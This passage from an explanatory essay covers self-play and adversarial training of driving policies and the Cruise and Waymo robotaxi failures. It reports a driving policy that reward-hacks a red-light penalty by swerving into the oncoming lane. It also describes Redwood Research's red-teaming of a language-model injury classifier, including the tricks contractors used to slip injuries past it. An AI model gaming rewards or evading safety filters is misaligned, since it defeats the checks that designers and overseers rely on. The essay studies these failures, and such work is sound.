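Smaller reward terms cover lane position, direction, progress, reversing and time. Gigaflow draws the weights at random for each simulated driver, whereas the engineers who tuned ACAS X searched for one good set of penalties. A driver with a collision weight of 3 loses 4 points for a crash at 10 m/s, while one with a weight of 0 loses 1. Drivers observe their own weights but not each other's, so each has to cope with traffic in which some cars run red lights and a few drive against the flow. For a test, the researchers can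 choose weights that produce a careful driver.

Because of this variety, the policy still encounters dangerous situations in training after it has become skilled. The researchers also made up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles and made up to 10% brake hard at random moments. They excluded these drivers' own experience from training, so the policy learned to avoid erratic drivers without learning to drive like them.

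Even so, most moments in the simulation are uneventful. Gigaflow therefore discards every step whose advantage is close to zero. The advantage is the difference between how well an action turned out and how well a second network, the critic, predicted it would. This filter removes about 80% of the data and more than doubles training speed. In a smaller run without the filter, the policy scored substantially lower on one benchmark and failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time.

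The filter is a practical version of the better estimate in Liu and Feng's theorem, which sets the contributions of ordinary scenes to zero. It also largely avoids the bias of oversampling, because RL multiplies each step's contribution to the policy update by its advantage, and the discarded steps would have changed the policy very little.

### How good is the Gigaflow policy?

The Gigaflow policy scored 93.8 on Val14, the set of ordinary nuPlan scenes on which PDM-Closed scored 92. On Waymax it collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for a behavior-cloned policy. It also beat hand-designed experts on three sets of routes in CARLA, a simulator with staged hazards. The policy received no further training for any of these tests, although Gigaflow's training maps are variants of CARLA's.

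Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed the remaining collisions and blamed the policy for very few. Of the 15 collisions in nuPlan, nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians on fixed paths, and two from other cars that ran red lights. Of the 187 in Waymax, they considered five avoidable and the policy's fault.

The researchers' treatment of CARLA is more debatable. A fifth of the policy's infractions in CARLA involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and didn't react to the car. The researchers count these as a limitation of the benchmark and say preventing them would require drastic overfitting. But the child in Santa Monica also ran into the road, and a driver can reduce that risk by passing parked cars slowly. Gigaflow gives a policy little reason to learn this, because it does not explicitly simulate objects that block the view. The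 driving policy also controls Gigaflow's pedestrians, so most of them try to avoid collisions too.

In simulation, the policy drove an average of 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents. The researchers compare this with a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, but the two figures measure different things. Every other driver in the simulation was a copy of the same policy with its weights set for caution, and the researchers had removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion. The result shows that cautious copies of the policy rarely have incidents when driving with each other, but it provides little evidence of how the policy would perform among human drivers.

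### A way around the red-light penalty

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed the same approach with the aim of eventually driving a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes, using a similar reward with random weights. Their two networks, a Transformer and a simpler design called Deep Sets, were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The Transformer trained on 57 years of driving and Deep Sets on 630. Both did much worse than Gigaflow:

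| Test | Gigaflow | Tartu, Transformer | Tartu, Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard test routes (score out of 100) | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| CARLA LAV routes | 99 | 17 | 27 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes | 92 | 23 | 18 |
| Waymax collisions | 0.43% | 2.20% | 4.32% |

Collisions explain little of the gap between the Transformer and Gigaflow in CARLA. The Transformer hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, but it left its route, got stuck, ignored stop signs and ran red lights. Less training, smaller networks and unfamiliar maps may explain some of these failures, but the red-light violations exposed a flaw in the reward.

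In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light is a colored line across the lane that enters the intersection. A car that touches the line while it is red gets a penalty of up to 1. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so a car can swerve into that lane and enter the intersection without a red-light penalty. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations by the Transformer and found that about 16% happened this way. This is reward hacking, because the policy avoided the penalty without doing what the designers wanted.

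Another term penalizes the swerve for going against the direction of the lane. At its largest weight, this penalty is about 0.025 per tenth of a second, or 0.25 for a swerve that lasts a second, compared with 1 for crossing the line. Waiting has no direct penalty, but it delays every later reward, including the 0.25 for each waypoint, so the swerve can become the best option if the light stays red long enough.

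Raising the red-light penalty would not fix this, because neither swerving nor waiting triggers it. Sisask and colleagues propose penalizing cars for driving through the intersection on red, whichever lane they entered from. They note that Gigaflow had very few such violations despite what seems to be a similar setup, but don't explain the difference.

In most of the other 84% of violations, the car crossed the line legally, but the light turned red before it was fully inside the intersection. CARLA counts this as running a red light, but the training penalty did not apply to it.

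### What a crash penalty leaves open

The Tartu researchers also tested traffic rules that had no reward term. In 63 scenes, a car on a side road with a yield line met a car on the main road. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the yield lines changed who gave way in only one scene, so the policy had apparently learned to avoid crashes without learning what the lines mean.

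At crosswalks, the policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians who were waiting at the curb. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it usually passed behind them instead of stopping, and in 15% of scenes it drove past in front of them. Failing to yield doesn't necessarily cause a collision, so the penalty does little to discourage it.

Each simulated driver had its own penalty weights, so the study also shows how the size of a penalty affects behavior. Drivers with a very low off-road weight left the road more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no further difference. Drivers with a collision weight below 0.1 made up a tenth of the population. At least one of them would appear in 19% of random pairs, but they were involved in 49% of collisions.

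Even a very large crash penalty can't teach some driving conventions through self-play. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each can move to its own left or its own right. They pass safely if they make the same choice and crash if they don't. Copies of a policy never crash if they all move left or all move right, so the penalty favors neither convention. But a policy that has settled on the left will crash every time it meets a human driver who moves right. Raising the penalty from 1 to 1,000 doesn't prevent these crashes, because copies that share a convention never incur the penalty in training.

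Designers can settle such questions by adding reward terms, as Gigaflow does for lane direction, or by training the policy on examples of human driving.

### Adding 30 minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call their method "spiced" self-play. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The researchers first use behavior cloning to train a policy τ on a small amount of human driving, then freeze it. They train the driving policy π from scratch by self-play, minimizing

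L = L_PPO + λ · E[D_KL(τ(·|o) ‖ π(·|o))]

L_PPO is the loss of a standard RL algorithm, proximal policy optimization, and pushes the policy toward more reward. The second term is a penalty for differing from the clone. The KL divergence in it compares the two policies' action probabilities after the same observation o:

D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a|o) · log(τ(a|o) / π(a|o))

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. Suppose the clone brakes with probability 90% and drives on with probability 10%. If the new policy has the same probabilities, the divergence is zero. If it brakes half the time, the divergence is 0.37, and if it brakes only 1% of the time, 3.8. So the policy pays most for almost never doing what the clone would usually do. The weight λ is only 0.075, which lets the reward override the clone when the two conflict.

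The average E is over observations from the new policy's own driving, while BC-SAC's imitation term applies only to recorded states. The clone can therefore guide the policy after it has strayed from the recordings, though probably less reliably.

The clone, trained on 30 minutes of data, drove poorly, completing only 37% of test scenes without crashing or leaving the road. The policy that used the clone as a guide completed 97%. Self-play therefore supplied most of the driving skill, and the human data mainly changed how the policy used that skill.

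Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 held-out scenes from Waymo's public dataset, with the other road users replaying their recorded paths. They counted a collision as the car's fault if the other road user was in front of the car and the car was moving toward it. SMART is an imitation model with additional closed-loop training.

| Policy | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
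|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of an imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving. With only 10 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell to 1.4%, but total collisions rose above the rate for self-play without human data.

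The 30-minute policy also left the road more than twice as often as the one without human data. Both policies completed about 97% of scenes without any failure, so the human data changed the kind of failure more than the total. Accepting more road departures for fewer collisions may be worthwhile, but the at-fault rate alone doesn't show the increase in departures.

The method also needs recorded data beyond the 30 minutes of demonstrations. Self-play took its road layouts, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. The policy depended heavily on this data, which is much cheaper to collect than good demonstrations. With only ten scenes, its at-fault collision rate was 14%, even with the same 30-minute clone.

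### What the human examples changed

The clearest change was in speed. The policy finished a scene in 6.4 seconds on average with human data and 3.8 seconds without it. The reward encourages speed because a goal loses 1% of its value every tenth of a second, so it is worth 0.53 after 6.4 seconds and 0.68 after 3.8. If a crash halfway through subtracts 0.83 and ends the drive, hurrying raises the expected reward even when it adds almost 10 percentage points to the risk of a crash, which few human drivers would accept to save 2.6 seconds.

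In the researchers' videos, the spiced policy also keeps a longer following distance, yields at intersections and avoids cutting in. A crash penalty doesn't specify any of these habits. They keep a car out of situations where its safety depends on how other drivers react, which matters more when those drivers are people than when they are copies of the same policy.

Crashes were also milder with human data. The average change in velocity on impact fell from 2.1 to 1.8 m/s, and the largest fell from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s. Cornelisse and colleagues also report that the share of crashes above 15 mph fell from 23% to 2%. But their breakdown for the policy without human data implies an average of at least 2.6 m/s, which conflicts with the reported 2.1 m/s, so the size of that fall is uncertain.

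Cornelisse and colleagues show that a small clone can replace much of the work of designing reward terms for comfort, lane position and sensible speed. They do not show that human examples work better than a carefully designed reward. Their policy without human data had none of these terms, while Gigaflow's reward covers all three in some form, and they did not test a Gigaflow-style reward on the same scenes.

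An earlier method, *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025), used far more human data for the same purpose. It guided self-play with a large imitation model, τ, trained on Waymo's dataset. At each step, the policy π gets a reward equal to the log probability that τ assigns to its action, as well as a KL penalty. This penalty runs in the opposite direction, D_KL(π ‖ τ), and penalizes the policy most for actions to which τ assigns very low probability, such as swerving where people wouldn't.

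On Waymo's measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles human traffic, SPACeR scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for self-play alone and 0.766 for the best imitation model. It also ran about ten times faster than the imitation models. With guidance from an imitation model, removing the reward for reaching the goal did not reduce performance, which suggests that the imitation model can also teach some goal-directed driving.

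### Indirect evidence about rare situations

The policies in Cornelisse and colleagues' experiment had not trained on the test scenes, but most of these scenes were ordinary. Each lasts nine seconds, and in many of them the car hardly interacts with anyone. The other road users can't respond to what the car does. The low collision rates are therefore only indirect evidence about rare cases.

The researchers also tested the policies on the 200 scenes in which the car's recorded path crossed those of other road users most often. Human examples still helped self-play in these harder scenes: the 30-minute policy's at-fault rate rose to 2.6%, compared with 4.9% for self-play without human data. SMART, the imitation policy trained on 52 days of data, had a rate of 2.7%. The paper states that the spiced policies kept the same lead over SMART on these scenes, but the figures show no meaningful difference.

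Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that their training scenes contain too few difficult interactions. They suggest training the policy more often on scenes it handles poorly, and adding blind drivers as Gigaflow does. Both changes would bring back dangerous situations, which become rarer in self-play as the copies of the policy improve.

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *SHRED*. They trained cars, pedestrians and cyclists together by self-play, without human driving data. Each type has its own way of moving and its own reward, and a car gets twice the usual collision penalty for hitting a pedestrian. They then tested the driving policy on interPlan, the 80 altered scenes with wrecks, jaywalkers and construction zones on which PDM-Closed scored 42.

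SHRED scored 67.5 on interPlan, well above the imitation planners FlowDrive and Diffusion Planner. RAD, whose designers knew what kinds of scenes interPlan contains, scored somewhat higher. SHRED's random starting positions and destinations don't reproduce those scenes, although its simulated pedestrians sometimes jaywalk. SHRED's result is the best evidence so far that self-play can prepare a policy for unusual road scenes without demonstrations.

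The pedestrians and cyclists seem to have contributed to this result. A version that trained only the cars, with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists, scored 54.2. The gap was much smaller on a larger set of 335 scenes, at 70.1 against 66.7. Chang, Wu and colleagues warn that self-play may not produce right-of-way conventions and traffic rules that are missing from the reward, and it did not do so for the yield lines in Tartu. They suggest adding a small amount of human data where it is available.

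## Training on scenarios built to cause failures

Self-play produces dangerous scenes only as a by-product, and it produces fewer of them as the policy improves. Developers can instead use an attacker, a program that controls other road users in a simulation and searches for situations where the current policy fails. Unlike Waymo's difficulty ranking, which picks hard scenes from recordings, an attacker can create scenes that no car has recorded.

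Training alternates between the attacker and the policy. Suppose a recording shows a van passing in the next lane. The attacker tries different paths for the van and finds that the policy crashes if the van cuts in sharply. A plausibility constraint limits the search to paths that a real driver might take. Without it, the attacker could make the van ram the car from the side at full speed, which no policy could avoid. The policy then practices the cut-in until it brakes in time, and the attacker searches again. It may now find that a gentler cut-in just before a junction causes a crash.

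### Searching for failures to test a car

The same kind of search can also be used just for testing, as in the stress tests of ACAS X. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used it to measure how often a self-driving car crashes. They trained an attacker with RL to decide when the most dangerous nearby vehicle should make a hostile maneuver. The other vehicles drove as people do in recorded traffic.

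Crashes were too rare for the attacker to learn from ordinary training. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted every time step in which no crash was close and joined the rest, so that the reward at the end of a drive went only to decisions that could have affected it. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. An attacker trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause crashes, while one trained on the full data learned nothing useful.

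Importance weights then correct for the extra crashes caused by hostile traffic. On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of tests with hostile traffic and in about one in six million with normal traffic, so each crash in hostile traffic counted, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash. Estimating the crash rate in normal traffic to within 30% took 91,000 tests this way instead of 190 million.

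Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With normal traffic, they would have needed more than 20 million on each. The accuracy of the estimates depends on how well the researchers modeled normal traffic. The attacker could vary only the movements of other vehicles, not conditions such as the weather.

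None of this made the car safer. Feng and colleagues suggested that the near misses they generated could speed up training, but left that for future study. Training also calls for weighting the data differently. A test needs the weights to give a correct crash rate, but in experiments by Bronstein and colleagues, full weighting removed most of the benefit of training on hard scenes.

### An attacker that stays close to real traffic

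*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a method called ADV-0 that does train the driving policy on its failures. Its objective is

max over θ, min over ψ, of J(θ, ψ)

where θ stands for the parameters of the driving policy, ψ for those of the attacker, and J is the policy's expected total reward. The reward pays for progress, speed and reaching the destination, and subtracts 10 for a collision or for leaving the road. Earlier attackers mostly aimed for collisions. ADV-0's attacker tries to lower the whole reward, so it also looks for ways to make the car stall or leave the road.

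The ideal attacker chooses another road user's path Y in scene X with probability

P_attack(Y | X) = P_traffic(Y | X) · exp(−J(Y)/τ) / Z

P_traffic is the probability of that path in a traffic model trained on Waymo's recordings, J(Y) is the policy's reward when it meets the path, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A lower temperature τ makes the attacker favor harmful paths more strongly. Suppose a van cuts in 1% of the time, and cutting in lowers the policy's reward by 10. At a temperature of 5, the attacker makes the van cut in about 7% of the time, and at a temperature of 1, more than 99%. A path with zero probability in the traffic model keeps a probability of zero at any temperature.

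The traffic model proposes 32 paths for one road user in a recorded scene. The program estimates the policy's reward for each path by comparing it with the policy's latest drives through the same scene, which is much faster than simulating all 32. It then picks a path at random, favoring those with low estimated rewards. The policy drives the scene with that path and learns from the result by RL. Occasionally, the program updates the attacker's copy of the traffic model to make harmful paths more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original.

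These constraints keep the attacks fairly realistic. The average penalty for unnatural driving was 9.8 for randomly chosen paths, 11.4 for ADV-0's attacks, and 12.0 for attacks chosen only to cause collisions. The broader goal also changed which failures the attacker found. Attacks aimed at collisions caused a crash in 57% of scenes and another kind of failure in 8%, compared with 51% and 21% for ADV-0.

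### Results against other attackers

The researchers also tested the policies against three other attackers to see whether the policies had learned to handle more than ADV-0's attacks. The first follows hand-written rules for cutting in front of the car. The second, an earlier training method called CAT, picks whichever of the traffic model's proposed paths is most likely to cause a collision, but never updates the model. The third, SAGE, comes from *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) and balances hostility against realism.

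The table gives crash rates on 100 scenes held out from training, averaged over six RL algorithms with five runs each. All policies trained on the same 400 recorded scenes, with or without attacks.

| Trained on | No attack | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Hand-written attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |
| Hand-written attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
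| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| ADV-0, traffic model never updated | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% |
| ADV-0, full method | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |

Against the three attackers not used in its training, the driving policy trained with the full method crashed in 25.0% of scenes on average, compared with 33.9% for one trained on recordings alone. CAT achieved about half of this 8.9-point reduction. Attacking the whole reward instead of causing collisions probably accounts for most of the next 2.4 points, and updating the traffic model added 1.9. The smaller differences are uncertain because there were only 100 test scenes.

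CAT and SAGE build on the same kind of traffic model as ADV-0, so their attacks may resemble the ones in ADV-0's training. The hand-written attacks are the most independent test, and the crash rate fell by 30% on them, more than on the CAT or SAGE attacks. ADV-0's policies also handled the hand-written attacks better than policies trained on them.

But even the best of these policies crashed in 16% of ordinary scenes, so the experiment doesn't show whether attacks would help a policy that rarely crashes.

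The researchers also used ADV-0 to fine-tune two planners that had learned by imitation. Averaged over the five kinds of test, PlanTF's crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% and SMART's from 39.6% to 30.5%. But fine-tuning also introduced a reward with a large penalty for planned paths that hit something. Without a comparison in which the planners got the same reward but no attacks, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the attacks.

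### Hunting for injuries in fan fiction

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to apply the idea to language models. Its more ambitious aim was to make one kind of failure extremely rare, even when people deliberately tried to cause it. The researchers, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, chose a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. Given three sentences of a story, their system had to add a fourth in which no character was injured.

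One language model generated possible continuations, and a second, the classifier, scored how likely each was to contain a new injury. The system discarded any continuation that scored above roughly 0.2%. The classifier first learned from 166,210 passages, mostly fan fiction, that contractors had labeled.

The researchers then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first, contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier still missed. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers kept the total number of training passages the same by replacing some of the original ones with attacks, so any improvement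 came from the kind of data and not the amount.

| Measure | Before training on attacks | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless ordinary passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

New failures took about twice as long to find, but the miss rate on ordinary text didn't change. It was already very low because of the strict, hand-set threshold. The test was also too small to detect a modest improvement, with only two misses with or without the training.

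In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022), published four months after the paper, Ziegler called the tone of the team's original blog post "too positive" and expressed regret for "giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished." The team had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, but they fell well short.

In follow-up work, one of the researchers had spent about 40 minutes with the tool before writing a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass the filter. Another check showed that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. With the threshold at 50%, it judged more than 99% of the held-out passages from the last round safe, although most contained injuries.

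The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and Ziegler thought it was too small to learn much from about 6,000 attacks. Today's far larger models might learn more from the same examples. Ziegler also cautioned that flaws in the training process could explain the weak results, so the project didn't rule out the approach.

### Robust to which failures?

Ziegler's assessment also questioned the doubled search times. Many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, so the classifier may have learned to recognize signs of those tricks instead of injuries. For example, if contractors tend to hide injuries behind odd word choices, a classifier can catch them by flagging odd words, but it would still miss an injury described in plain prose. This can happen whenever a model is trained on failures that an attacker found, and the same doubt applies to training Claude on scenes like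 those in its test.

Ziegler proposed retraining much more often, so that each trick stops working soon after an attacker finds it. Later driving experiments give this idea mixed support. In ADV-0's tests with one RL algorithm, policies trained with no attacker crashed in 34.4% of test scenes. The rate rose to 37.8% when the attacker was tuned against the initial policy and then left unchanged, but fell to 25.5% when the attacker kept adapting. In *Adv-BMT* (2025), which generates collision scenes from Waymo recordings, adaptive attackers did only slightly better than a fixed set of scenes.

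Ziegler also wanted contractors to look for the most blatant failures, since most of their examples were borderline. In driving, however, ADV-0 did worse when it always chose the most harmful path, probably because such attacks overwhelm a policy early in training. The two points are compatible because a blatant injury that a classifier misses is easy for people to label and should be easy to learn from, while the most harmful path for a van may be one that no driver could survive.

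Real events are a better check than a rival attacker. The ADV-0 researchers searched 500 other recorded segments for very close calls, hard braking and unusual movements. When other vehicles reacted to the car, policies trained with ADV-0 had a near miss in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for training on recordings alone. In the scenes with unusual movements, which come closest to testing rarity rather than danger, the rate was 59% for ADV-0 and 82% for recordings alone.

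This is encouraging, but the groups seem to have contained only 16 to 37 scenes each. The researchers also defined a near miss as a close call without a collision, so a policy can lower its near-miss rate by crashing more, and they gave no crash rates for these scenes. Other measures suggest a real improvement, since the average shortest time to collision rose from 0.59 to 0.99 seconds.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also offers a mathematical guarantee for real traffic:

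J(real) ≥ J(attacked) − (√2 · γ / (1 − γ)) · V_max · √KL

Here V_max is the highest possible total reward, γ is the discount factor, and KL measures how far the attacker's traffic model has moved from the original. With the paper's γ of 0.99, the fraction equals 140. In a long training run KL reached 0.27, so the bound subtracts about 73 times V_max and guarantees nothing. The subtracted amount is smaller than V_max only when KL is below about 0.00005.

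The proof also assumes that real traffic resembles the original traffic model. The researchers state that the guarantee covers rare but plausible events, not events the model can't produce. The attacker can change how one road user moves, but it can't add a child who wasn't in the recording or a light aircraft landing on the highway. Better sources of attacks can widen this range. *RCG* (2025) criticizes CAT and a similar method for producing unrealistic behavior to cause collisions, and bases its own attacks on the patterns of real crashes. This adds failures that a model of normal traffic would rarely produce, but only kinds that have already happened.

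### Too many emergencies

A policy that keeps meeting extreme attacks may learn to drive too timidly. If a truck swerves into the car from half a meter away, braking and steering both end in a crash, so the policy can't learn which is better, only to avoid being near trucks or to avoid driving. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that unconstrained attacks can remove the useful learning signal and leave a policy overly conservative. It proposes choosing attacks by how much the policy can learn from them, which changes as the policy improves. Many of the aircraft networks of Cone and colleagues did become overcautious, alerting in every encounter after training on too many near collisions.

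In the driving experiments, well-chosen attacks did not have this effect. On ordinary scenes, ADV-0's policies completed 74% of the route, compared with 69% for policies trained on recordings alone. Some of that gain comes from crashing less, since a crash ends the drive, so speed is a more direct measure of caution. In ordinary traffic, the policy trained with SAGE drove 29% faster than one trained with CAT and crashed about as often, so the choice of attacks matters a good deal.

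ADV-0's reward also helps because it favors progress and speed. A car that stalls whenever another driver behaves aggressively therefore counts as a failure, and the attacker will exploit the stalling until the policy learns to keep moving. Fine-tuning still had a small drawback in one test, where PlanTF's penalty for straying from the target speed rose by 19%, which the researchers attribute to more cautious driving. Its collision penalty fell by 69%.

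Training the injury classifier on attacks didn't make it more cautious, but its strict threshold already made it reject about a quarter of harmless passages. These rejections did little damage because the language model could write another sentence. Readers rated the filtered stories almost as highly as unfiltered ones. A car can't undo unnecessary braking, so driving policies can tolerate far fewer false alarms.

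## Two robotaxi failures, with a struck pedestrian and with stopped school buses

The rule-based planners in nuPlan received the exact position of every object around them. A car on a real street must estimate those positions from its sensors, and a fixed response can go wrong if the car misreads the scene. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, dragged a pedestrian because it misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. From 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, and some kept doing so after Waymo fixed the fault it had blamed.

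### What the Cruise car perceived

Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis of the collision by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise had hired. Stanford CIS (2024), a research center at Stanford Law School, pointed out that the public version is heavily redacted and that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants. The timings come from the car's recordings, so they are less open to dispute than Exponent's judgments about what a human driver could have done.

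On the evening of October 2, a pedestrian was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against the signal. A human driver in a Nissan, one lane to the left of the Cruise car, hit her at about 22 mph without braking. She tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof and fell into the Cruise car's lane.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her; the Cruise car is tracking both correctly |
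| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | The software identifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and a slight turn to the right |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| +5.8 | The software detects a fault and orders an immediate stop |
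| +8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Before the first impact, the software checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would cross the car's own path, but not whether they would hit each other. Exponent concluded that the second collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation that the car could have avoided the second collision by braking 0.78 seconds before contact, which gave it about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan's impact to start braking. A human driver would probably have needed longer, since Exponent allows two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a second to brake.

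### Why the car pulled over

After a crash, the collision detection subsystem in Cruise's software chose what the car did next. According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulled over, and in others it stayed where it was. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash.

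The subsystem located the impact using the position where the car had last tracked the object. The pedestrian was lying on the ground, and the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only a raised leg bent toward the next lane. The subsystem therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It was programmed to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software didn't treat the spot as a valid place to stop, and the car drove on.

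The software failed to keep identifying her as a pedestrian, but that made no difference at this stage. Exponent explains that the subsystem treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user. The car therefore responded as if its side had hit a person, and its programming still let it move. A rule to stay still after any contact with a person would have prevented the dragging, even though the car misjudged where the impact occurred.

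Such a rule would sometimes make the car block a lane unnecessarily. But with the penalties from the earlier braking example, 1 for a needless stop and 1,000 for a crash, the car should pull over only if it is at least 99.9% sure that nobody is in front of or under it. It can't be that sure after a few patchy sightings of a leg.

A camera on the left side of the car showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but didn't identify or track them. The dragging ended because the left rear wheel was turning differently from the others. The software classified the mismatch as a mechanical fault, and its fixed response to such faults was to stop the car. This response helped in a situation it wasn't meant for because its trigger was broad and didn't depend on recognizing a person.

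Exponent says an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. Checking is a habit that applies to almost any bump, so people don't need experience of this particular accident to act correctly. Demonstrations of that habit might help a learned policy, although Exponent didn't test this. A larger penalty for injuring pedestrians would not have helped the subsystem locate her.

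### What the Cruise recall changed

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. According to the recall report, the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise updated the collision detection subsystem and said that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on October 2.

The report doesn't explain how the update works. If it only locates impacts more accurately, the car could still pull over after some other misreading. If it keeps the car still after more kinds of collision, it would also protect people in situations that Cruise hadn't identified.

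Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles with the old software. By the rule of three, showing on the road that an update had brought the rate below that would take 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision. Waymo's fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week in late 2025, according to NHTSA figures in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. At that pace, the test would take between 15 weeks and almost three years, so in practice developers have to check such a fix mainly in simulation.

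NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) cites the recall and the end of Cruise's operations, and it reports no independent test of the update.

### Waymo's cars stop for the bus, then drive on

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, with some exceptions on wide or divided roads. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

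The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses. According to a letter from the district's lawyer quoted by Transport Topics, five came after November 5, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. In one case, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car drove past the bus.

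Waymo explains the school bus failures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo says these features caused no such problem until a software release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. TCAS engineers had run into the same difficulty when correcting one part of their logic changed other parts.

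Between November 5 and 17, Waymo installed an update so that its cars would no longer put clearing the way ahead of staying stopped for an active school bus. The update also improved the cars' behavior around buses in other ways that Waymo doesn't describe. On December 10, the company filed a recall covering all 3,067 affected vehicles, which already had the update. Waymo counted 12 related citations and no collisions.

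Installation took 12 days, so some of the five violations after the November 5 letter may have involved cars still running the old software. That would make Waymo's assurance premature, but it wouldn't mean the fix had failed. The later violations are harder to explain this way. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) describes one on December 19, when a Waymo car drove through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a bus. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses* mentions another violation on January 19, when children were waiting to cross.

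The September release may not have been the only cause of the violations. Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating "increased rates" of passing school buses, which implies that some cars had passed them before. Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, so at least one probably came before the release. Correcting the order of two priorities would not prevent violations that had a different cause.

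### The wrong answer on January 12

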